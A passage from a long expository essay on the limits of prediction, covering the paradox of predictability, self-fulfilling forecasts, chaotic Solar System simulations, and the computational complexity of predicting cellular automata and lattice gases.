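Rummens and Cuypers think this goes too far, because an observer outside a deterministic universe could always predict what happens in it, including the choice. Inside the universe, the starting conditions fix both the forecast P and the action A, but they don't guarantee that P equals A, so a forecaster there may fail. The outside observer's forecast is not an event in the universe, so it can match A without affecting anything in it.

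The contrast may be less important than they thought. In a later defence of their position, *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens (2022) grants that a forecast can be both correct and physical if it stays in the predictor's memory. The problem arises only when the predictor reveals it. He also concedes that the idea of an outside predictor is poorly defined and might be better dropped. For the box with two lights, a bystander who says nothing would do as well as an observer outside the universe.

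Ismael asks what would happen if an all-knowing forecaster inside the universe had to enter its forecast into the box. Something would have to go wrong each time, as in stories where a time traveller sets out to kill his grandfather and slips on a banana peel. She finds it implausible that ordinary physics should require such accidents, so she argues that no part of a deterministic universe can have all the information it needs to foresee everything. In Newton's physics, however many past events a forecaster knows about, there could always be another that will interfere. In relativity, the light-cone limit has the same effect.

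This is a good argument against an all-knowing forecaster, but the puzzle arises even without one. A technician who knows the wiring can predict the box quite well for the next minute, without information about distant stars, but still fails when the forecast has to go into the box. Ismael's other point, that the forecast is one of the causes of the flash, explains this better. The forecaster would have to know its own prediction before it could predict correctly, and each new prediction changes what it has to predict.

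Victor Gijsbers argued in 2021 that all versions of the paradox come from undecidability, meaning that no calculation can determine what will happen. Rummens replies that in some clear cases everyone can work out what will happen. If the forecaster enters 0 by default, for example, the box will flash red. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) denies that the paradox has any implications for determinism or for the predictability of deterministic systems.

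The box doesn't seem to count against determinism. Its behaviour follows from its wiring and its input, and the only limit is on what a forecaster can truthfully tell it. Wolpert's theorem is stronger because it applies even to machines that have no contact with each other, but it doesn't count against determinism either. Exact laws could fix what both machines print, and one of the two answers would still be wrong.

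### Forecasts that come true anyway

Secrecy is the simplest protection, but a forecaster who acts on a secret forecast may reveal it. Scriven describes an insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver with a bad record. The driver realises that the agent expects another accident, takes more care, and proves the agent wrong. Scriven advises a predictor with secret information to save it for an occasion when the gain is very large, because the subject may notice and adapt.

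A contrary subject with n options can defy at most n − 1 different forecasts at once. If the box's only options are red and green, and one forecaster predicts red while another predicts green, one of them must be right, although neither can be confident of being the one.

A forecaster who has to publish can try to allow for the reaction. If f(P) is what happens after the publication of forecast P, the forecast comes true when

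P = f(P)

Mathematicians call such a value a *fixed point* of f. A subject with two options can react to a forecast in only four ways: always choose 0, always choose 1, choose the predicted option, or choose the other one. Only the last has no fixed point, so Rummens and Cuypers seem too pessimistic in expecting equations of this kind to have no solution in general.

Forecasts of quantities often have one too. Imagine an election between two candidates in which one of them would get 56 per cent of the vote if nobody published a poll. Some voters dislike a one-sided result, so each point above 50 in the published forecast costs the leader half a point:

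f(P) = 56 − 0.5 × (P − 50)

If the pollster publishes the actual finding of 56, the leader gets 53, and publishing 53 gives the leader 54.5. A forecast of 54 lowers the leader's result by two points, to exactly 54. The pollster can find this number by solving the equation, or by privately feeding each result back into the formula, which gives 56, 53, 54.5, 53.75 and so on towards 54.

The social scientist Herbert Simon showed that a public forecast can in principle be correct even when people react to it. The main condition is that the result changes smoothly with the forecast, without jumps. An election result always lies between 0 and 100 per cent, so a forecast of 0 can't be too high and a forecast of 100 can't be too low. If the condition holds, some forecast in that range must be exactly right. The same reasoning applies to some machines built to defy forecasts. If a dimmer switch responds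 to a forecast brightness of P per cent by setting the lamp to 100 − P, a forecast of 50 is correct.

Scriven objected that voters' reactions may well jump at 50 per cent, where the forecast winner changes. Suppose a candidate will get 47 per cent of the vote if the published forecast is above 50, and 53 per cent otherwise. Then no published forecast can be right. If the candidate starts with more support, so that the two results are 52 and 58, a forecast of 52 comes true despite the jump.

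He also thought a contrary person could defy probability forecasts. If the predictor says the person will choose from a certain half of the options r per cent of the time, the person does so 100 − r per cent of the time. But this rule also has a fixed point, since a forecast of 50 per cent would be correct. To defy every such forecast, the person would need a rule with a jump in it.

Even where a fixed point exists, the pollster has to know how people would vote without the poll and how they will react to it. Scriven observed that the method works only because the voters lack this information. They could get it by repeating the poll and studying the reaction, and then a single rich contrarian, or a group of voters acting together, could spoil the forecast.

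These difficulties are greatest in elections and markets, where people adjust their behaviour to what others expect. In principle they can occur in astronomy too. Scriven pointed out that a forecast of a comet's return might lead people to intercept and destroy it. Rummens and Cuypers mention the more usual case of Jupiter. The people and machines that calculate its orbit exert a tiny gravitational pull on it, but astronomers can safely ignore this. Jupiter's position, f(P), is therefore practically the same whatever forecast P is published.

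## The Solar System: a model that runs far ahead of its subject

Astronomers can predict Jupiter's position thousands of years ahead, and they don't have to account for anyone's reaction to the prediction. *The JPL Planetary and Lunar Ephemerides DE440 and DE441* (Park, Folkner and colleagues, 2021) describes two sets of *ephemerides*, tables of where the planets and the Moon will be, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The longer set runs from the year −13,200 to the year 17,191, so it extends about 15,000 years into the future.

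### One planet and a formula

A single planet orbiting the Sun repeats the same elliptical motion on every orbit. As with the traffic light, a forecaster can drop the complete cycles and work only with the time left over.

The calculation uses the *eccentricity* e, which is 0 for a circle and approaches 1 as the ellipse gets more elongated. It also uses an angle M, the fraction of the orbital period that has passed since the planet was last closest to the Sun, with 2π standing for a full period. M is not the planet's actual direction, because the planet moves faster when it is near the Sun. Kepler's equation corrects for this by relating M to a second angle, E:

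M = E − e sin E

Simple geometry then gives the position. The distance from the Sun, for example, is a(1 − e cos E), where a is half the length of the ellipse.

Suppose a planet much like Mercury has a period of 88 days and an eccentricity of 0.2, and we want to know where it will be after a million orbits and 22 days. The million orbits return it to its starting point, so we only need to calculate the last 22 days. They are a quarter of a period, so M is π/2, or 1.5708. Kepler's equation has no exact formula for E, but we can start with the guess E = M and put each guess into M + e sin E to get a better one. The guesses are 1.5708, 1.7708, 1.7668 and 1.7670, and further rounds hardly change the result. A forecast for 22 days ahead would take the same amount of work.

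The forecast takes the same amount of computation however far ahead it reaches, but its error grows with time. If the orbital period is wrong by one part in a million, the forecast will be off by a whole orbit after a million orbits.

### Eight planets in six-day steps

The real planets also attract each other, so their orbits don't repeat exactly. *Is the Solar System stable?* (Laskar, 2012) recounts how Henri Poincaré showed in the late nineteenth century that no formula of this kind can describe the planets' motion for all time. For long forecasts, astronomers therefore simulate the planets step by step.

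The steps can be long because the Sun exerts most of the force on each planet. Even Jupiter has only about a thousandth of the Sun's mass. *Optimizing WHFast512 in x86 Assembly* (Dagli and Rein, 2026) describes a method that handles the Sun's pull separately from the pull between planets. The program first uses Kepler's equation, which has no equivalent for the whole system, to move each planet along an ellipse as if the other planets did not exist. It then corrects the velocities for the pull between each of the 28 pairs of planets. This makes the error roughly a thousand times smaller than treating all the forces alike. Laskar puts the step for a conventional method at half a day if the simulation includes Mercury, but programs that split the motion can take steps of about six days.

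Laskar had gone further in the 1980s by averaging the equations over the planets' orbits. The averaged equations describe only the slow changes in the shape and tilt of the orbits, not the planets' positions. They had more than 150,000 terms, but he could take steps of about 500 years and cover 200 million years in a few hours of computing.

### What the model leaves out

A simulation of this kind describes each planet by three numbers for its position and three for its velocity, plus a fixed mass. The state of all eight planets is therefore a list of 48 numbers. The model leaves out the Earth's oceans, weather and inhabitants, and doesn't track its roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms individually.

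These omissions barely affect the orbit. A perfectly round planet attracts distant objects exactly as a point of the same mass would, and the effect of a slight bulge fades quickly with distance. Storms and earthquakes move material within a planet, but the forces involved act in equal and opposite pairs and cannot shift the planet's centre of mass, so a forecaster can predict the orbit without knowing anything about them.

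Rein, Brown and Kanda (2025), in *On the statistical convergence of N-body simulations of the Solar System*, also leave out asteroids, tides and the Sun's loss of mass, and they treat the Earth and the Moon as one body. Whether an omission is safe depends on the question. Oppolzer calculated his eclipse tables thirty years before Einstein published general relativity, and they were still good. But relativity makes Mercury's ellipse turn by an extra 0.43 arcseconds a year, roughly a ten-thousandth of a degree, which matters greatly over billions of years. According to Laskar, the chance of a planetary collision within 5 billion years is about 1 per cent with relativity and 60 per cent without it.

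Leaving out a physical effect can also extend a forecast. The longer of the two NASA ephemerides omits a friction effect inside the Moon, because including it makes the calculation go wrong far into the past. This makes it less accurate for the present century than the shorter ephemeris, which covers only 1550 to 2650.

### A lead of several trillion to one

Hippke (2026), in *Mean-element Parareal*, simulated the eight planets for 5 billion years, roughly the time the Sun has left as an ordinary star. One processor core needed 5.8 hours. Five billion years are about 44 trillion hours, so

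speed ratio = 44 trillion hours ÷ 5.8 hours ≈ 7.6 trillion

and a year of planetary motion takes about four millionths of a second. By sharing the run among 64 cores, Hippke cut the time to 52 minutes, for a speed ratio of about 50 trillion. Dagli and Rein collected run times published since 1951 and found that the time for such a simulation has halved every two and a half years on average.

The term T/r in the inequality d + T/r < T is negligible here, so a forecast of the planets could be late only if astronomers took too long to gather their observations.

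### Where the lead ends

This enormous speed does not make the forecasts accurate for 5 billion years, because the planets' motion is chaotic. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. *Mathematical modelling in Physics* (2025) gives the rule. If the error is ε₀ at the start, then after a time t it is

ε(t) = ε₀ e^(λt)

where λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*, the average rate at which a small difference between two states grows. (If λ is negative, differences shrink.) The inverse, 1/λ, is the *Lyapunov time*, in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.72.

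Suppose a forecast stops being useful when its error reaches Δ. This happens at the time T for which ε₀ e^(λT) = Δ. Dividing by ε₀ and taking logarithms gives the *prediction horizon*:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε₀)

Laskar found in 1989 that the inner planets have a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years. If the Earth's initial position is off by 15 metres, the error grows to 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, in about 115 million years, and nobody can then tell which side of the Sun the Earth will be on. The ratio of the two errors, Δ/ε₀, is 10 billion, and the horizon is its natural logarithm, about 23, times 5 million years. Laskar's own figure is 100 million years because he uses the rounder rule that errors grow tenfold every 10 million years, whereas a Lyapunov time of exactly 5 million years gives tenfold growth every 11.5 million.

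Better measurements help very little, since the initial error appears only inside the logarithm:

| Initial error | Prediction horizon |
|---|---|
| 15 m | 115 million years |
| 1.5 m | 127 million years |
| 15 cm | 138 million years |
| 1.5 cm | 150 million years |

Each tenfold improvement in measuring the Earth's position adds 11.5 million years to the horizon. To double the original horizon, astronomers would have to locate the Earth to within 1.5 billionths of a metre, the width of about ten atoms. *Indeterminism and classical mechanics* (2026) describes a more chaotic hypothetical case, an asteroid for which an error of 1,000 kilometres grows to the Earth–Sun distance in ten years. Measuring its position to the nearest metre, a million times more precisely, would extend the horizon to only 22 years.

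*How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) gives the conventional limit on forecasts as two or three Lyapunov times. Forecasts of the planets last for 23 because astronomers know the planets' positions so precisely. An error grows only about twentyfold in three Lyapunov times, so the convention suits systems whose initial uncertainty is already a noticeable fraction of the error the forecaster can tolerate.

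The horizon formula covers only the exponential growth of error, which Laskar measured with averaged equations that do not track a planet's position along its orbit. A simpler error affects that position first, because a planet on a slightly larger orbit takes slightly longer to go round. By a formula that Hippke gives, an error of 15 metres in the size of the Earth's orbit would put the Earth about 1.4 million kilometres out of place after 10 million years, even without chaos. This drift grows only in proportion to time, however, and the exponential error overtakes it near the horizon.

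The formula does not include the computer's speed. Computers also add errors, because they round each number to about 16 digits. Hippke found that when two runs differ only in this rounding, the planets' computed positions become completely different within about 100 million years.

### Probabilities in place of positions

Past the prediction horizon, the program runs as fast as before and still applies the law of gravity at every step, but it can no longer predict where the planets will be. Each run shows only one of many futures compatible with the measurements. Astronomers therefore start many runs from slightly different positions and count how many produce a given outcome.

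*Existence of collisional trajectories of Mercury, Mars and Venus with the Earth* (Laskar and Gastineau, 2009) did this with 2,501 runs of 5 billion years each. In about 99 per cent of them, the planets carried on much as they do now. In the other 1 per cent, Mercury's orbit became very elongated, in many cases until the planet hit Venus or the Sun. In one of these runs, Mars's orbit became unstable too. Laskar and Gastineau repeated the end of that run 201 times with small changes, and Mars hit the Earth in 29 of the repeats and Venus did in 18.

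Astronomers cannot predict which side of the Sun the Earth will be on in 200 million years, but they can be fairly confident that it will still be in orbit. The giant planets are even more predictable. In Laskar's simulations, the shapes of their orbits stayed within almost the same range for billions of years.

Computing speed matters again here because estimating the probability of a rare event takes thousands of runs. *A new paradigm for reproducing and analyzing N-body simulations of planetary systems* (2017) puts the 2009 study's computing time at more than 6 million hours, which is about 100 days per run. Hippke's program would need 5.8 hours per run. *Simple physics and integrators accurately reproduce Mercury instability statistics* (Abbot, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) combined several studies into a set of 9,601 runs and found that the logarithm of the frequency with which Mercury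 becomes unstable rises steadily between 1.3 and 5 billion years from now. This suggests that a single mechanism operates throughout that period.

A forecaster who wants only probabilities can use a cruder model. Rein, Brown and Kanda ran 1,200 simulations with time steps of between 3 and 60 days. With steps of up to 6.5 days, about 1 per cent of the runs became unstable, as expected. With steps of up to 32 days, more than a third of Mercury's year, the share was only about 2 per cent, and the instabilities came at realistic times. Such long steps distort the early growth of errors, but over billions of years chaos erases the details of the starting state anyway. Beyond 32 days the results were useless because far too many runs became unstable, and did so far too early.

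Some errors don't average out, though. Rein, Dey and Tamayo (2026), in *Democratic heliocentric coordinates underestimate the rate of instabilities in long-term integrations*, examined a common way of separating the Sun's pull from the other forces. No planet became unstable in 2,360 runs with steps of about six days, although the usual rate would have produced more than twenty cases. Mercury can become unstable when its ellipse slows to nearly the same rate of turning as Jupiter's, because Jupiter's tugs then build up. The program's error made Mercury's ellipse turn slightly too fast whenever the orbit became elongated, which moved it away from Jupiter's rate. With steps ten times shorter, instabilities returned in 1.3 per cent of runs, so the faster runs had agreed with each other but given the wrong probability.

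### Passing stars

All these studies treat the Solar System as isolated. That is a good assumption for an eclipse table, but over billions of years other stars pass close to the Sun. Nobody can list these encounters in advance, so in *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, Kaib and Raymond (2025) drew them at random, using the known numbers, masses and speeds of nearby stars. In one of their runs, a star with a quarter of the Sun's mass passed at 55 times the Earth–Sun distance after 1.3 billion years, and every inner planet was eventually lost.

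Passing stars raise the odds of Mercury becoming unstable by an estimated 50 to 80 per cent. Pluto, which earlier researchers had considered completely safe for 5 billion years, has about a 5 per cent chance of becoming unstable. The Earth has about a 0.2 per cent chance of colliding with another planet or leaving the Solar System. Passing stars also make the giant planets' orbits less regular than they had seemed. The rate at which Jupiter's elliptical orbit turns varied about a thousand times more between simulations with stars than between simulations without them.

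The exact percentages are uncertain. Kaib and Raymond used the coordinates that suppress Mercury's instabilities, and only one of their 1,000 comparison runs without passing stars lost a planet, a tenth of the usual rate. Five runs with passing stars lost one. Both counts are small, but four of those five runs included an exceptionally strong stellar encounter, and the odds of that happening by chance are below 1 in 100,000. They conclude that a passing star is the most likely cause of any instability in the next 4 to 4.5 billion years.

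## Cellular automata and particle gases: exact prediction and coarse prediction

Kepler's equation lets astronomers predict where a lone planet will be without computing the steps in between, but they have to follow the eight planets together step by step. Systems with one-line rules that a computer can follow without rounding errors help show why some systems have such shortcuts and others seem to have none.

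A *cellular automaton* is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, that all update at once by the same rule. A cell's next state depends only on the current states of the cell and its near neighbours. John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam introduced these systems in the 1940s to simulate biological self-reproduction, as Israeli and Goldenfeld recount in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*.

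In the simplest kind, which Wolfram studied, the cells form a single row. Each cell is white (0) or black (1), and its next colour depends on itself and the cell on either side. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a colour to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram numbered them by reading the eight outcomes as a binary number. These five rules appear below:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
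|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

### A rule with a shortcut

Under Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. This operation is *exclusive-or*, written ⊕. If 1 is black and 0 is white, then 0 ⊕ 1 = 1 and 1 ⊕ 1 = 0.

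Suppose we want the colour of one cell after 1,024 steps. To find it by simulation, we compute every cell that could influence it. The last step needs one update, the step before needs three, the step before that needs five, and so on back to the start. The first 1,024 odd numbers add up to 1,024², so the simulation takes 1,048,576 updates.

There is a much quicker way. Call the starting colours x₀ for the cell itself, x₁ and x₂ for the cells to its right, and x₋₁ and x₋₂ for those to its left. After one step the left neighbour is x₋₂ ⊕ x₀ and the right neighbour is x₀ ⊕ x₂. After two steps our cell is therefore

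x₋₂ ⊕ x₀ ⊕ x₀ ⊕ x₂ = x₋₂ ⊕ x₂

because anything combined with itself by exclusive-or gives 0. Two steps of Rule 90 amount to a single step with neighbours twice as far away. The same cancellation works on the stretched rule, so four steps give x₋₄ ⊕ x₄, and ten doublings give the colour after 1,024 steps as x₋₁₀₂₄ ⊕ x₁₀₂₄. One operation on two starting cells replaces about a million updates.

Other numbers of steps need a little more work. A thousand is 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, so a forecaster can cover it in six jumps, and the answer is the exclusive-or of 2⁶ = 64 starting cells. The worst case below 1,024 is 1,023 steps, which takes ten jumps and 1,024 starting cells. Rule 90 is one of eight *additive* rules, in which each outcome is the exclusive-or of some of the three cells, and the method works for all eight.

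### Rules with no known shortcut

Rule 30 looks no more complicated in the table, but if it starts from one black cell in a white row, the column of cells below that cell looks random. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) reported that the column does not become periodic in the first billion steps, but nobody had proved that it never does. He offered $10,000 for an answer to each of three questions, listed in Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram Announces $30,000 in Prizes in Rule 30 Contest*. One is whether the effort of computing the nth cell of the column must grow at least in proportion to n.

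That question is a concrete case of computational irreducibility, for one rule, one start and one column, and nobody appears to have answered it. Wolfram's general claim is also a hypothesis. He sorted automata into four classes by their behaviour: those that settle down completely, those that become periodic or nested, those that look random, and those in which localised structures travel and interact. From numerical experiments he concluded that most automata in the last two classes are irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld call the definition of irreducibility somewhat loose, because it is often unclear how to compare running times on different kinds of computer.

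Every rule has some shortcuts. For Rule 110, a programmer could store the result of running every pattern of 15 cells, or three blocks of five, for five steps, which determines the middle block. The table would have 32,768 entries, and one look-up would replace 45 updates. A table for longer blocks would skip more steps, but its size grows exponentially. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that many patterns cannot occur under Rule 110 once it has run for a while, so a table for blocks of 21 cells needs only about 3 per cent of its entries, but that is still nearly 300 million billion. Wolfram calls such gains "superficial reducibility", because they divide the work by a fixed factor and leave its growth unchanged.

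Much more is known about Rule 110 than about Rule 30. It produces structures that move across a regular background and collide, and Matthew Cook proved that arrangements of these structures can carry out any computation. This makes Rule 110 universal in Turing's sense, so some questions about its eventual behaviour are *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm answers all of them correctly. For example, no general method can determine whether a given pattern will ever die out, although running the rule for a million steps gives the state at that point.

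A forecaster can have a shortcut and still not know how a process ends. In October 2026 researchers from Google DeepMind and Cambridge described a system, based on the AI model Gemini, that studies small Turing machines with six internal states. According to the Russian news report *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), the system discovered rules that cover many steps at once for 11 machines that nobody had documented before, and proved them in the proof checker Lean. It is still unknown whether any of the 11 machines ever stops.

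### Logic gates made of particles

Because irreducibility is so hard to prove, computer scientists have asked the more manageable question of how much a very large number of processors could help.

The class *P* contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class *NC* contains the problems that a parallel computer with a polynomial number of processors can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the logarithm of the problem's size. Adding a million numbers is in NC, because processors can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish in 20 rounds. Predicting Rule 90 is in NC for the same reason, since a cell's later state is an exclusive-or of starting cells, which processors can also combine in pairs.

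A problem in P is *P-complete* if every other problem in P can be translated into it by a fast parallel method. If anyone found an NC algorithm for one P-complete problem, all of P would be in NC. Most computer scientists believe that P is not contained in NC and that some problems have to be worked through more or less in order. The standard example of a P-complete problem is finding the output of a circuit of logic gates. Each gate's output depends on the results of earlier gates, and it is hard to see how to evaluate an arbitrary circuit without going through it level by level.

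Moore and Nordahl showed in *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* that a gas of colliding particles can act as such a circuit. A *lattice gas* is a cellular automaton whose cells hold moving particles. In the simplest version, particles travel along the lines of a square grid. Two particles that meet head-on both turn by 90 degrees, while two that meet at a right angle continue unchanged.

A particle moving up a certain column stands for "true", and its absence stands for "false". To compute "a and b", the designer sends one particle down towards signal a and another down towards signal b. If a is present, it collides with the particle coming down and the two move off sideways. The same happens with b. If both are present, a sideways particle from one collision meets a sideways particle from the other head-on, and they turn into one particle going up and one going down. The upward particle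 is the output, which appears only if both a and b were present.

To compute "not a", two particles are set to collide and trigger a second collision that creates the output. If a is present, it hits one of them first and the output never appears. These two gates, with ways to delay and split signals, are enough to build any circuit. Moore and Nordahl also had to keep leftover particles from hitting the signals. They then repeated the construction on a triangular grid, for a gas that researchers use to simulate real fluids.

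Predicting either gas is therefore P-complete. Because the gas evaluates a circuit of n gates in time proportional to n, Moore and Nordahl could also bound the speedup from parallel computing. Anne Condon had studied square circuits, whose n gates form √n levels of √n gates each. She proved that evaluating them takes parallel time of about √n, unless parallel computers can speed up every problem in P by at least some power of its running time. If they cannot, no parallel computer can predict t steps of the gas in time that grows substantially more slowly than √t.

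Ignoring constant factors, the theorem leaves open the possibility that a parallel machine could predict a million steps of the gas in a thousand steps of its own, since √t is a thousand when t is a million. Moore and Nordahl conjecture that no such method exists and that the time has to grow in proportion to t. They reason that particles travel only a limited average distance between collisions, so processors can work out little independently. Jonathan Gorard's 2018 slowdown theorem is an attempt at a more general lower bound, for computational irreducibility in physical systems.

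Rule 110 is in a similar position. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed in 2006 that it can imitate another computer in a polynomial number of steps, which makes predicting it P-complete. Universality alone did not establish this, because the imitation might have needed exponentially many steps. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) concludes that finding a cell in row N requires going through each step in sequence, but the theorem does not establish that. If P and NC differ, the parallel time cannot shrink to a power of the logarithm of N, but it might still shrink to the square root of N.

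### How far to trust these limits

Both results depend on unproved assumptions about computation, and a related assumption, the *exponential time hypothesis*, was refuted in October 2026. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a long list of short logical conditions can all hold at once. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, reports that an OpenAI model refuted it with an algorithm whose time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), slightly slower than exponentially. Anthropic also announced a refutation. Hundreds of studies had relied on the hypothesis, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), although the complexity theorist Ryan Williams had long doubted it in public.

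Researchers also occasionally prove that another problem is in NC. Aaronson's *Bipartite Matching Is in NC* describes a 2026 proof that parallel computers can quickly solve the well-known problem of matching two groups, such as workers and jobs. But nobody had shown that problem to be P-complete, so the proof doesn't put any P-complete problem in NC. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis doesn't settle whether P equals NC either, or even the more famous question of whether P equals NP, which Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) still lists as open. Neither result refutes the belief behind the lattice-gas theorem, but a forecaster should treat that belief as a well-supported conjecture.

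The result is also limited in practice because P-completeness concerns the worst case. The proof uses particles carefully arranged into a circuit, so it does not show that a gas with a random start is equally hard to predict. *Diffusion-limited aggregation*, in which wandering particles stick together into branching clusters, is also P-complete, yet Moore and Nordahl cite a parallel algorithm that, on average, predicts the result faster than step-by-step simulation.

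Liu and colleagues built their serial scaling hypothesis on results of this kind. They argue that many problems that matter in machine learning need more steps in sequence, and that adding processors is not enough. They compare an easy Sudoku, where a solver can fill in many squares independently, with a hard one, where each square depends on others. They list cellular automata and the motion of many interacting bodies among the problems that are probably serial. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed in 1982 that perfectly elastic billiard balls can carry out any computation, so a method that predicts every arrangement of balls would also have to predict every computer.

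Liu and colleagues state two limitations. A problem can be serial in general even if most instances that arise in practice are easy to parallelise, and a parallel method may find a good enough approximate answer. The Solar System illustrates the first limitation. It has many interacting bodies, but the Sun dominates their motion and they are not arranged to act as a computer.

### Computing all the steps at once

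A forecaster can ask which particular systems a parallel computer can predict faster than they run, rather than considering the worst case. *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues, 2025) found that, for one family of methods, the answer depends on the system's Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which small differences in its state grow or shrink.

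The methods exploit how easily linear steps combine. If one step turns x into 2x + 1 and the next turns x into 3x + 2, both together turn x into 6x + 5. Parallel processors can combine a long chain of such steps in pairs, so T steps take about log T rounds. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (Gonzalez, 2026) traces this work to the 1970s. In 1975 Laurent Hyafil and H. T. Kung showed that parallel processors speed up linear recursions but in general cannot do the same for a large class of nonlinear ones.

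For a nonlinear system, the computer starts with a guess at all T states. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It checks how far each guessed state is from what the dynamics would produce from the state before it.
2. It replaces the dynamics near each guessed state with a linear approximation.
3. It solves the resulting chain of linear steps in parallel, which gives a better guess.
4. It repeats this until the mismatches disappear.

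The gain depends on the number of repetitions. If the Lyapunov exponent is negative, errors shrink on average along the trajectory, even if the system passes through unstable regions. About log T repetitions are then enough for T steps, and each takes about log T time. The total time is about (log T)², provided that any temporary growth of errors doesn't get worse as T increases. For a million steps this is around 400, again ignoring constant factors.

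In a chaotic system, a guess can have small mismatches and still be far from the true trajectory. Suppose the guess is slightly wrong at the first step and then follows the dynamics perfectly. Every later mismatch is zero, but the initial error grows exponentially, so the later states are completely wrong. In the worst case, each repetition corrects only one more state, so the computer needs T repetitions to correct all T states.

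Gonzalez and colleagues tested the parallel method on nine chaotic systems over 30,000 steps. The Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in air, needed all 30,000 repetitions, and even the easiest system needed 697. They also tested *observers* of the same systems, which receive partial measurements of a system and reconstruct the rest of its state. The measurements keep correcting the observer, so its errors shrink. Every observer needed between 2 and 14 repetitions. In another experiment, which ran recurrent neural networks on a modern graphics processor, the parallel method was about ten times faster than ordinary simulation when the dynamics were stable and about ten times slower when they were chaotic.

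However, an observer needs measurements for the whole period, so it can quickly reconstruct what has happened but cannot forecast what will happen next.

A forecaster may have an even simpler shortcut when the effect of a system's earlier states fades over time. Suppose a system responds to a known series of inputs, and any difference between two states halves at every step. Twenty steps shrink a difference about a millionfold, so a forecaster who wants only the state at step 1,000,000 can start from an arbitrary state at step 999,980, run the last 20 steps, and be almost exactly right.

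A negative exponent helps, but a system can have a shortcut without one. In Rule 90, changing one cell always changes some cells later, but the rule still has a shortcut because it is additive. The limit for chaotic systems applies only to methods that work by reducing these mismatches, and it doesn't rule out smaller gains. For example, the planets' motion is chaotic, but Hippke's simulation ran nearly seven times faster on 64 cores.

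### Running first or simplifying first

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld point out that physicists rarely need a system's exact state. They ask whether an automaton could still have a simple large-scale description when there may be no way to predict its exact state without simulating every step.

To *coarse-grain* an automaton, they divide its row into blocks of N cells and give each block a single colour, so that several patterns share a colour and some information disappears. They then look for a second rule that predicts the colours of the blocks from those colours alone. Write a for a starting row, f for one step of the original rule, C for the operation that turns cells into coloured blocks, and g for one step of the new rule. The new rule must satisfy

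C(fᴺ(a)) = g(C(a))

for every possible start. On the left, someone runs the original rule for N steps and then simplifies the result. On the right, they simplify the start and run the new rule for one step. If the two sides always agree for one step of the new rule, they also agree for a thousand, because each step begins from a correct description.

The condition requires that any two rows with the same block colours now also have the same block colours N steps later. Otherwise, no rule for the blocks alone can be correct.

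Rule 146 produces a seemingly random pattern, but it passes the test when its cells are grouped in blocks of three. A block counts as black if all three of its cells are black, and white otherwise. The blocks follow Rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black. One step of Rule 128 corresponds to three steps of Rule 146.

The table of rules shows why this works. Under Rule 146 a cell turns black after 111, 100 or 001. Suppose three neighbouring cells are all black after a step, and consider the five cells they came from:

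- If the first three of the five were 001, the next overlapping triple begins with 01, and neither 010 nor 011 gives black.
- If they were 100, the next triple must be 001, and the one after that begins with 01, which fails again.
- If they were 111, the next triple must be 111 too, and so must the last.

Three black cells in a row can therefore come only from five black cells in a row one step earlier, those five from seven, and those seven from nine. A block of three cells is all black after three steps exactly when it and the blocks on both sides were all black at the start, so the blocks also follow Rule 128.

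The same colouring would fail with blocks of two. The rows 10 00 01 and 00 00 00 have the same block colours, because neither contains a black pair. But two steps of Rule 146 turn the middle block of the first row into 11, while the second row stays white, so the starting block colours don't determine the later ones.

### What the coarse forecasts tell

Simulating Rule 128 takes a third as many cells and a third as many steps, which cuts the work to a ninth. The rule also has a shortcut, because a block is black after t of its steps only if all blocks within distance t started black.

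But the forecast soon becomes uninformative. If each starting cell is equally likely to be black or white, one three-cell block in eight is entirely black at first. After three steps of Rule 146, a black block requires nine black starting cells, a 1 in 512 chance. After six steps it requires fifteen, a 1 in 32,768 chance. After that, the model almost always predicts that a block will not be entirely black, which is correct but leaves seven possible patterns for its cells.

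Other coarse descriptions keep more of what people care about. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic, in which a black cell is a car that moves one place to the right if that place is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in pairs and gave each pair one of three colours, for no cars, one car or two. The resulting model predicts where there will be empty road, flowing traffic and jams, without tracking individual cars.

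They found some coarse description for 240 of the 256 rules. For blocks of up to four cells, they checked every way of dividing the patterns between two colours, and they also ran a search that merged as few patterns as possible. They found no coarse description for the other 16, which are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the versions of these with left and right or black and white swapped. They do not know whether those rules have no coarse description or only one with larger blocks, though they suspect that more computing power would help.

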